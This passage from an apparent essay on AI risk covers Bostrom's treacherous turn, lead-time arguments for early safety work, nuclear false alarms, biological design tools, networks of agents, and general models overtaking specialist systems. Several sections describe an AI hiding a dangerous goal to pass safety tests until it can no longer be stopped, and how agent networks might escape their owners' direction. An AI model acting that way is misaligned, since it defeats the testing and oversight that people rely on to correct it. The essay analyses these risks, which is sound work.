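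The comparison assumes that the machine is far better than people at the relevant game. While it is weaker, people can presumably correct it, so the argument also needs a reason why they would fail to do so in time. Bostrom's reason is that a system with a wrong goal might behave well while it is weak, because bad behaviour would lead people to stop it, and act on the goal only when they no longer could. He called this the treacherous turn. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, he describes years in which smarter driverless cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders, and people conclude that the smarter a machine is, the safer it is.

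If this is right, passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose that 10 per cent of advanced systems have a dangerous goal, that safe systems always pass, and that dangerous ones hide their goal well enough to pass 90 per cent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that a system is dangerous only from 10 to about 9 per cent. If dangerous systems passed just 10 per cent of the time, a pass would lower it to about 1 per cent. The strength of Bostrom's warning therefore depends on how well dangerous systems can hide their goals, and finding that out requires evidence about how real systems behave.

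### Rutherford, Szilard and the argument from surprise

None of this predicts when general AI will arrive. Dafoe and Russell replied to people who thought it was far away with an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about the talk in *The Times* the next day. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same afternoon at a London street corner, though historians disagree about the exact day. In a chain reaction, a neutron striking an atom releases more than one further neutron, each of which can strike another atom, so the process multiplies. Dafoe and Russell concluded that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity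 than to underestimate it.

Rutherford was less wrong than the story suggests. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, points out that he was discussing reactions set off by proton beams, which were a hopeless way to produce energy. Szilard's idea used neutrons, which the nucleus does not repel because they carry no charge. The post also reports a suggestion by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford foresaw atomic weapons and played down the possibility to delay them. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise reports that he feared the release of this energy before the world had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the story is hardly an example of an expert being surprised, but it does show how little an expert's public statements may reveal.

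The correction makes Rutherford's case more like that of Andrew Ng, who saw no realistic path from the software he was writing to a dangerous machine. Ng could be right about that software, as Rutherford was about proton beams, and the danger could still arrive by another route.

Achieving the chain reaction took much longer than a day. Szilard did not know which element would work, and scientists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938. The first working chain reaction followed on 2 December 1942, more than nine years after Szilard's idea and about four years after the discovery that convinced other physicists. Katja Grace investigated the episode for a study that the Future of Life Institute's *New report* summarises. She found that Szilard had correctly predicted both the chain reaction and a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, so at least one person had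 years of warning.

One sudden breakthrough does not show that breakthroughs are usually sudden. People retell the story because it is striking, and there is no equally famous story about an expert who correctly called something distant. A fair test would list many technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, record what experts expected, and count the errors in each direction.

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that important technologies very often seem decades away five years before they appear. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader replied that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Another brought up nuclear fusion. Good's missed forecast supports these readers' objection, while AlphaGo's early success is evidence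 for Yudkowsky's claim.

Rutherford's case shows that a technology is not necessarily decades away just because a leading expert sees no route to it, but it is no basis for estimating how likely general AI is to arrive in any given decade.

### The argument from lead time

Russell had a better argument, which holds even if progress is gradual and the experts are right about the date. When to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take, as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells another of his comparisons, in which aliens e-mail humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an out-of-office reply.

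Suppose that the necessary safety work takes *L* years, and that *W* years pass between a clear sign that general AI is close and the arrival of a dangerous system. People who wait for the sign have *W* years in which to do *L* years of work. Waiting fails whenever

*W* < *L*.

If the work takes *L* years and the sign leaves *W* years to finish it, the work must start at least *L* − *W* years before the sign appears. For illustration, if the work takes 15 years and the sign leaves 6, it must start 9 years before the sign. If the sign leaves 20 years, the work can safely wait until the sign appears.

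Nobody knows how long the work will take or how many years the sign will leave for it, and this uncertainty makes waiting riskier than it looks from the averages. If the work takes either 5 or 15 years and the sign leaves either 8 or 20, with each combination equally likely, then on average the work takes 10 years and the sign leaves 14. But in one of the four combinations, the work takes 15 years and people have only 8.

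Etzioni was confident that the sign would leave "ample time" to design off switches and decide what AI must never do, which amounts to claiming that *W* would be at least as large as *L*. *Response to Oren Etzioni* argued that an advance showing that general AI is near cannot also leave a great deal of time. It compared his advice to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak starts to spread. Etzioni could have answered that *L* is not fixed either. Work that takes a handful of researchers 15 years might take a worldwide emergency project much less, and Russell himself expected such a project for the asteroid.

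The asteroid comparison also makes the case for acting now look stronger than it is, because astronomers would know both that the asteroid was coming and when. People can use the inequality to work out when waiting would fail if the danger is real, but not how likely the danger is.

### Whether this is Pascal's wager

Etzioni compared the case for early preparation to Pascal's wager, objecting that a huge stake can make any probability look decisive. Some of the early writing is open to this objection. Good wrote in 1970 that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to come soon, its repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them. Bostrom said something similar in 2003. But both meant the chance of the machine arriving soon, and neither thought the chance of its ever arriving was tiny. Good expected it within the century, and Bostrom saw no good reason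 to call the chance negligible within the lifetimes of people then alive.

How much the probability of extinction matters depends on whose lives people count. If they count only the 8 billion or so people now alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which justifies a large effort. A one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to less than a hundredth of one death, which justifies almost none. If people also count everyone who might otherwise have lived in the future, the stake can become so vast that even a one-in-a-trillion chance looks important, and Etzioni's objection applies again. The case for safety work is therefore more secure when it leaves those future people out.

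The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny, and Dafoe and Russell cited a survey of AI researchers in support. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts a similar exchange between two physicists. Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about the prospects for a chain reaction, and Fermi called it a remote possibility. When Rabi pressed him, Fermi put it at 10 per cent, and Rabi did not accept that this was remote.

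*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about his 2020 essay, points out that Etzioni's objection would no longer apply if the probability were more than tiny. Its writer, who had studied Pascal's wager at length, doubted that any principled line separates risks too unlikely to bother with from the rest. This admission is awkward for both sides, but a 10 per cent risk is well above any plausible line.

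### Whether anyone can work on machines that do not exist

Ng had doubted that useful work was possible yet, and even a serious risk with a long lead time is no reason to start work that cannot succeed.

Bostrom accepted part of this. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about *Superintelligence*, he said he had aimed partly to make enough progress for people to see specific research projects they could pursue. By 2019 Russell had such a project at Berkeley, on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this approach, the machine starts out uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence, instead of receiving a fixed objective. *Book Review* (2020), a review of *Human Compatible*, describes the approach as succeeding at some very hard parts of a problem on which earlier attempts had failed.

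A small calculation shows why the uncertainty helps. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2. If it lets the owner stop the plan, and the owner knows which case is real, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the expected value rises to +6. The machine therefore does better by the owner's standards when it leaves the off switch alone. This result helps with the problem Good raised in 1970, and it applies to any machine that reasons this way, however it is built.

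It also has limits. A machine that is certain of its plan gains nothing by deferring to its owner. If the owner's decisions are no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth only +1 and the machine should ignore the owner. Researchers also still have to find a way to make a real system reason like this.

Work on existing systems is also useful. Brookings argued in July 2025 that there was "still plenty of time" to deal with superintelligence, partly because it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research at even a technician's level. Within a year, that premise no longer held. But Brookings also thought that studying the faults of present systems might provide valuable clues about later ones, which is a reason to continue that work however distant superintelligence may be.

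Early work is probably less efficient than late work, because some of it will concern designs that nobody builds. If each early year achieves only a fraction *e* of what a year after the sign would achieve, people must start (*L* − *W*) / *e* years before the sign. If early years are a third as productive, the 9-year head start in the earlier example becomes 27 years. Unless early work is useless, its inefficiency is a reason to start sooner, although in this example each year of progress then takes three years of early work.

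## How narrow systems could themselves contribute to a catastrophe

Bostrom, Russell and Good worried about machines that nobody had built yet. Other people think a system with a single skill could help cause a catastrophe, because the harm a machine can do depends on both how clever it is and what people connect it to. In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Alan Bundy made an exception for a dumb machine with the authority to launch weapons of mass destruction.

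### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Bundy's example was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile shield that President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983 and that newspapers called Star Wars. Satellites would detect Soviet missiles at launch, and X-ray lasers would destroy them on the way up. This had to happen within seconds, so no person could check the computer's decision. Bundy was one of many computer scientists who argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started the war Reagan hoped to prevent. Nuclear explosions were to power the lasers, so a false alarm could have set off nuclear devices in space, which Soviet commanders might have mistaken for an attack.

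David Parnas, a computer scientist who had often advised on American defence projects, sat on the panel that studied SDI's computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why the software would not be trustworthy. He published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reported that other members thought Parnas had judged an undeveloped concept too hastily, and that the panel's job was to find problems and try to solve them.

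They disagreed largely about testing. According to Peace Magazine's *Star Wars*, the head of the original SDI study estimated that an adequate test would take fifty million debugging runs, or about 95 years at one run a minute on one computer. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed exhaustive simulations of different nuclear attacks, arguing that these would be realistic because a computer cannot tell a simulation from the real thing. It also expected the system to let human commanders manage the defence as a whole. But commanders who set the rules in advance are not checking each decision, and simulations include only the attacks somebody has thought of.

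Bundy and some Edinburgh colleagues met British defence scientists working on SDI, who admitted that they shared the critics' analysis. The Americans later turned the programme into one he called saner. By then the end of the Cold War had removed much of the original reason for SDI, so the change doesn't show that technical warnings are enough to stop a dangerous system.

### False alarms and the people who caught them

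The critics had good reason to expect false alarms. In October 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. Bundy mentions that a flock of geese set off another alarm.

The most frightening false alarm in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, happened on 9 November 1979. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. The aide then rang back to correct the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, the aide rang again to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. During the alert, ten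 fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

Software that simulated a Soviet attack to test the computers had somehow reached the live warning display. The simulation was dangerous because of the same property that the Heritage Foundation valued in simulations.

In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip apparently caused a false warning of a missile attack. Routine messages gave the number of incoming missiles as "000", but the fault replaced some of the zeros with twos. Commanders saw reports of 2 missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

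PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains how officers recognised the 1979 alarm as false. Neither the radars that could detect approaching warheads nor the satellites that could detect launches showed an attack. The check relied on a person in the loop who had separate evidence and a few minutes to examine it.

Human checks on attack warnings mattered because false alarms can far outnumber real attacks. If a warning system never misses a real attack but gives one false alarm a year, and a real attack comes once a century, then 100 of the system's 101 warnings per century are false. A machine that retaliated automatically would probably start a war within its first year or so. Even if people catch 99 out of every 100 false alarms, one gets through per century on average. The actual rate of false alarms was higher for a while, with four in the seven months to June 1980.

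Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told President Carter to expect more false alarms but said that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, pointing out that the same alarms could have gone worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a warning of American missiles and judged it false, partly because of what he called a "funny feeling", according to Gizmodo. People may be less willing to trust such a feeling when they already expect an attack.

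The Soviet Union also built a system, called Perimeter, that relied much less on human judgement. If nuclear bombs went off and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would send firing orders to the missiles. The Soviet leaders wanted this automation because they feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. Their reason did not depend on anyone believing that the machine was intelligent.

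### The Manhattan Project comparison

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would have been narrow and would have taken many specialists years to build, but neither fact made it safe. The need for specialist effort limits who can build a system and how soon, but not what the finished system can do.

The atomic bomb is another example of a technology that was dangerous even though it did only one thing and took a great deal of work to build. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people for about three years to produce the first bombs. An aircraft with a crew of twelve then dropped one of them on Hiroshima.

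Specialist effort does offer some protection. Eighty years later, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a policy report on AI and global security, uses a formula that helps to show how much protection this is:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat covers who might cause harm and what they can do. The need for specialist effort reduces the threat by keeping most people out, but it does not change the consequence. If a system is so hard to build that the threat falls to a tenth, but using it would do a hundred times as much harm, the risk is still ten times as large.

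The comparison between the atomic bomb and narrow AI breaks down in one way that favours the sceptics. The bomb's designers set out to build a weapon, and the bomb itself releases the energy that kills people. A Go program destroys nothing unless somebody connects it to something destructive. The Manhattan Project shows that a technology can be narrow and laborious to build and still be dangerous, but it doesn't show that any particular narrow AI is dangerous.

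Narrow AI also differs from the atomic bomb in a way that should worry computer scientists who dismiss the danger. Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and hard to make, whereas copying a finished program costs almost nothing. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, has contrasted nuclear weapons, which a few powerful actors control, with climate change, which results from everyone's choices. Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes this contrast in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and applies it to AI. A narrow system may begin as the work of a few specialists, as the bomb did, and end up in the hands of many people who could never have built it.

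### Military decisions

Bundy's exception applies only if somebody gives a machine authority over nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to do this, but that AI is still making nuclear war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. A country that fears falling behind may deploy a system before testing it properly. Its commanders may then act on a wrong assessment, or have too little time to question it.

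In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) gives a reason to expect that people will keep control of the most important decisions. On a battlefield, a faster reaction can win the fight, so commanders have a strong motive to hand tactical control to machines. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, speed matters less, and people can evaluate a machine's advice before acting on it, so the motive to hand over control is weak.

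This argument is persuasive for most strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war over a disputed island. It is much less persuasive for nuclear retaliation, because the president would have only three to seven minutes to decide. SDI would have had even less time to respond, so its planners designed it to act without human involvement.

Keeping a person in charge is also less of a safeguard if that person sees only the machine's output. In 1979 the radars and satellites were separate from the computer that had gone wrong. If one AI system combined the radar and satellite data into a single assessment, the officer on duty would have no independent data to check it against. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the system before anyone uses AI for military decision support or near nuclear weapons. These measures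 address this weakness better than a rule that a human must authorize a launch.

Bundy's civilian example of the danger of speed was the "flash crash" of May 2010, when fast automated trading programs helped to send American share prices plunging. Most of the losses reversed within the hour. Each program was narrow, but together they produced a result that none of their owners wanted. The market could recover because people can reverse trades and prices can rise again, but nobody can call back a missile after launch.

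### Biological design tools

Some clearly narrow AI systems help biologists design molecules, for instance for new medicines. The fear is that somebody might use one to help create a dangerous pathogen. The Federation of American Scientists lists biological design among the high-risk uses of AI that need both approval in proportion to the danger and measures to keep people in meaningful control.

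Building a weapon from a design takes practical skill, and many people have found that reassuring. Specialists call this skill tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to learn from written instructions. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper for the RAND Corporation, argues that safety assessments which rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. One of its cases is a Norwegian extremist who managed the complex chemistry needed for a bomb.

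One man's success with explosives is limited evidence about biology. Both assessments also mainly concern general-purpose models, so they support the worry about specialised tools only indirectly. But the two kinds of AI may be hard to separate in practice. If a general-purpose model can explain a specialist's tool to a beginner, the tool being hard to use protects people less than it did at its release.

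### Slow accumulation

A narrow system could also add to the danger without controlling any weapon. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow Ord's distinction between existential risks and risk factors, which may not cause an existential catastrophe themselves but make one more likely or make people less able to respond. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead them to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

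Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways that AI already in existence in 2022 could contribute to a catastrophe. The programs that choose what people see on social media favour content that provokes strong emotions. This can spread false information and deepen political divisions, which make it harder for a country to agree on how to deal with a pandemic or climate change. Rivalry over AI may raise tension between nuclear powers. Facial recognition and other surveillance systems could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would itself count as an existential catastrophe.

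Drexler wrote in 2019 that current technology presented no catastrophic risks. His position conflicts less than it seems to with Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's, because a recommendation program can make a pandemic harder to control without being able to cause one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen set aside ways AI might reduce existential risk, such as helping to develop vaccines. They therefore identify plausible causes of harm but cannot show that narrow AI increases the risk overall.

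Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her main example is a story set in 2040. For years, AI has made manipulation, cybercrime and surveillance easier, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash. People no longer trust the news or their governments, so attempts to restore order fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

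The outcome depends on whether the damage builds up. For illustration, if each disruption does 10 units of damage and society can repair 12 units before the next one, it recovers completely every time, however many disruptions there are. But if each disruption after the first also reduces the capacity for repair by 1 unit, society can repair 12 units after the first, 11 after the second, 10 after the third, and so on. It still recovers completely from the first three disruptions, but 15 units of damage remain when the ninth arrives, and the total grows by more each time.

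Someone who looked only at the first three disruptions would have no reason to worry, so Kasirzadeh wants regulators to track how harms in different sectors combine. But societies also learn from disasters, and if each disruption increased the capacity for repair, the world would become steadily safer under the same model. Kasirzadeh's story shows how a collapse could happen but does not estimate its probability, and she calls for simulations and historical data to test the idea. The story is not purely about narrow AI, because it also includes capable AI assistants and agents, but she thinks the argument holds for narrower systems with extreme abilities.

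### When narrow systems work together

Bundy expected coalitions of narrow systems to automate much human work. Each system would do one task, while people would provide the general ability the systems lacked by directing the whole, noticing when a task was beyond a system's abilities and dealing with unusual cases.

Drexler thought that AI could supply general ability through a collection of services, such as translating, designing and testing, with some services coordinating the others and some developing new ones. In his view, nobody would need to build a single general machine with goals of its own. Even a translation service with superhuman knowledge of the world would only translate texts.

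Drexler considered this arrangement safer than a single powerful agent, because engineers could test the parts separately and use independent systems to check one another's work. He still thought it carried "ample risks". Criminals could use the services, and people could use them to build the dangerous kind of agent. He also saw no clear boundary between agents and other systems, and thought connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

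In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if general AI first appeared as a "patchwork AGI", a network of limited agents that can do together what none of them can do alone. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results.

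Networks of specialised AI agents could form for economic reasons. Using the most powerful model for every task is expensive, so businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough, which creates a market for specialised agents. Shared communication standards let these agents find each other and exchange work. General ability might then grow slowly as more agents joined, or arrive suddenly with a better program for dividing up tasks. People might not notice at first, since no company would have announced general AI and no single system would pass a test for it.

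Bundy's coalition could turn into a network of this kind even if the people stayed, because they might no longer direct it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents could set the objectives and hire human experts for narrow jobs or physical work.

Testing each agent separately would not be enough, because agents also interact. A network of 100 agents contains 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose rules for the network as a whole, including records of every transaction, legal owners for all agents and automatic "circuit breakers" that slow or stop activity when it changes too quickly. They think a network might be easier to govern than one general AI, because regulators can observe messages between agents more easily than they can interpret the inside of a single model. But they admit that agents are useful only if they can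 affect the outside world, and every connection that lets them do so could also let them cause harm there.

When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By late 2026 the leading models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so a single agent could probably write the financial report in the example. This weakens the prediction that general ability will appear first in networks. The problem of controlling networks remains, since more capable agents can also work together.

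### Whether these are really AI risks

A sceptic can reply that these are nuclear and biological risks with AI added, since a false alarm could not lead to nuclear war if there were no warheads. This is a good reason to work on arms control and public health as well as on AI, but it does not make AI's contribution negligible. As an illustration, if the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance over fifty years would be about 39 per cent. If AI raised the annual chance to 1.2 per cent, the fifty-year chance would rise to about 45 per cent.

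The sceptic has a stronger case in arguing that most such disasters would stop short of extinction. In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, described how he and two colleagues tried to work out how AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They began as sceptics and asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They concluded that it would be very hard but could not rule it out. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics were a bigger threat. If extinction is so difficult even for an AI that is trying to cause it, a faulty warning system is very unlikely to cause it by accident.

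Vermeer's team deliberately counted only the death of every human being, so their finding is little guide to the risk of a permanent collapse or an endless tyranny. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected than any earlier civilisation, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that a global collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered from it.

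## How much specialist work a new task needs now

A narrow system can do great harm if people connect it to weapons, but a system that could take on new tasks without being rebuilt would be a different problem. The sceptics thought the need for specialist work was an obstacle to building such a system. In a 2020 article reproduced in *Response to Oren Etzioni*, Oren Etzioni granted that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) was a general method, but held that applying it to any particular task still took extensive human work. If so, AI acquires abilities one at a time, and people decide which ones.

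### What AlphaGo's successors did without

DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games, gave it the rules and represented the board using features that people had chosen. The program could play only Go. DeepMind removed all four limits in under four years.

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that it still became stronger than the original AlphaGo. AlphaZero followed within months and reached the top level in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a single algorithm.

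Plaat finds it surprising that one design, AlphaZero, could play chess, shogi and Go. The games are very different, and shogi allows about 10⁷¹ positions while chess allows about 10⁴⁷. Strong chess and shogi programs had always relied on techniques made specifically for each game. AlphaZero was also slightly better at Go than AlphaGo Zero, even though it didn't use the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated.

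MuZero, introduced in 2019, did not need to be given the rules. It learned to predict the reward, the best move and the likely result, which all matter for planning. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), it matched AlphaZero in the three board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

| System | Human games | Hand-made features | Rules given for planning | What it played |
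|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | No | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

Etzioni's 2020 complaint about AlphaZero's narrow scope was reasonable, although MuZero had already extended the same approach to dozens of video games. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each board game, and the chess copy could not play Go. People also had to supply a working version of every game, including a signal for when the program had won. The successors therefore needed much less human work on data and method, but about as much as before on framing the problem and setting the goal.

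### Learning a task from a few examples

Language models reduced the specialist work that a new task needs. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, their next-word predictor, on dozens of other tasks. They typically gave it a text to continue, made up of 10 to 100 solved examples followed by a new question. For instance, a list of English words with their French translations would end with an English word on its own, and the most likely continuation was its translation. This method, called few-shot learning, leaves the connections in the network unchanged, so a new task requires no further training.

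GPT-3's results were uneven. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it got 86 per cent right, compared with 68 per cent for the best earlier system. It added two-digit numbers without a mistake, but got three-digit sums right only 80 per cent of the time and five-digit sums less than 10 per cent of the time. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences.

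GPT-3 was therefore a poor replacement for a purpose-built system on many tasks, but anyone could try it in an afternoon. The approach in Etzioni's lecture began with thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 needed about a page of them, and later models usually need only an instruction.

### Specialised and general systems in the same contests

A sceptic could reply that even if few-shot learning lets a general model attempt every task, specialist systems will still do better wherever quality matters. We can test this claim using two school olympiads, which AI companies have entered with both hand-tuned and general systems.

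At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), secondary-school students write programs to solve six difficult problems in ten hours. They earn points for each part of a problem separately and may submit up to 50 attempts per problem. In 2024, OpenAI entered o1-ioi. It was a version of o1, a general model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes what the company added for the contest.

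The team first gave o1 more training on programming problems. For the contest, they divided every problem into its scoring parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. They ran these programs on 256 test inputs, also generated by the model, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. They then ranked the groups with a formula whose weights they had tuned on problems from earlier years. Finally, the system submitted the best-ranked programs in rotation, starting with the hardest parts.

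With all this, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the human field but below the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored about 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model, without any of that machinery. The researchers gave it each problem whole, collected 1,024 programs for each one, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. It scored about 396, enough for gold. During training, o3 had also learned a way of checking its work that nobody had designed for it. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two outputs.

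On CodeForces, a site that rates competitive programmers, the same team could see what each addition was worth:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra programming training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3, with no hand-designed procedure | 2724 |

The comparison is imperfect because o3 had far more reinforcement learning and did not compete live, although the contest took place after its training data ended and the researchers checked that the problems had not leaked in. The result is best read as a newer general model overtaking an older specialised one. Hand-tuning added about 400 rating points to the same underlying model, but that advantage was gone within a year.

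Specialists still do this work when they want a particular model to perform better than it would without it. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with a model that anyone can download. They used a selection procedure much like the one OpenAI had dropped. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a fuller pipeline of problem collection, training and repeated correction, built for programming contests.

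The same change happened at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried that year's six problems with two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 did only geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved four, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

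A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, read the new problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, within the contest's time limit. It solved five of the six problems, for 35 points and a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general-purpose model and said it had used no method specific to the contest.

The problems change every year, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The preparation is easier to compare. In 2025 Google used no human translator and no separate program for geometry, but it still did some specialist work. It trained Gemini on additional theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added some general hints about olympiad questions. This work would also have helped with mathematics outside the contest.

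### Freelance projects and a new algorithm

Most paid work is longer and vaguer than contest problems, which have definite answers. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for money. The projects cover 23 categories and include architectural designs, animations, video games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few had taken more than 100 hours.

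An AI agent receives the brief and the files that the freelancer supplied, and must produce the finished work on its own. Trained evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The main result is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

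Alan Bundy expected many separate machines, each with one skill, but the same Claude model can attempt a floor plan and then an animation without being rebuilt. The index keeps 230 of its projects private, so developers cannot simply train a model on the answers.

The model failed on most of the projects, and its success on two-fifths of them does not show that AI can do two-fifths of all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to a client, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. A person also wrote every brief, so somebody had already decided what needed doing.

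An AI system's result in theoretical computer science goes beyond anything its makers could have taught it. The result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* on/off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition mentions three of the switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. More than twenty years earlier, researchers had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero.

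*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026 "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and Lean has checked the proof. OpenAI's AI independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

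The algorithm has no practical use so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of one broad design, however their details are chosen, would not beat the best existing ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This limit matters to engineers, but much less to the argument about specialist effort, because no specialist knew the algorithm and so none could have built it into Claude. AlphaGo's makers, by contrast, had at least designed the method by which it learned Go.

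"No human input" leaves out the people who trained the model, posed the question and established why the answer would matter. Anthropic describes another case, in which Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound related to the hypothesis. Sumner's contribution along the way consisted mostly of messages such as "keep going".

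Etzioni's claim described AI fairly when he formed it, but it is now false for many tasks that people do on computers.

### Where the specialist work went

The sceptics' best reply is that specialist effort has moved from building a separate system for each skill to building the skills into one system before it goes on sale.

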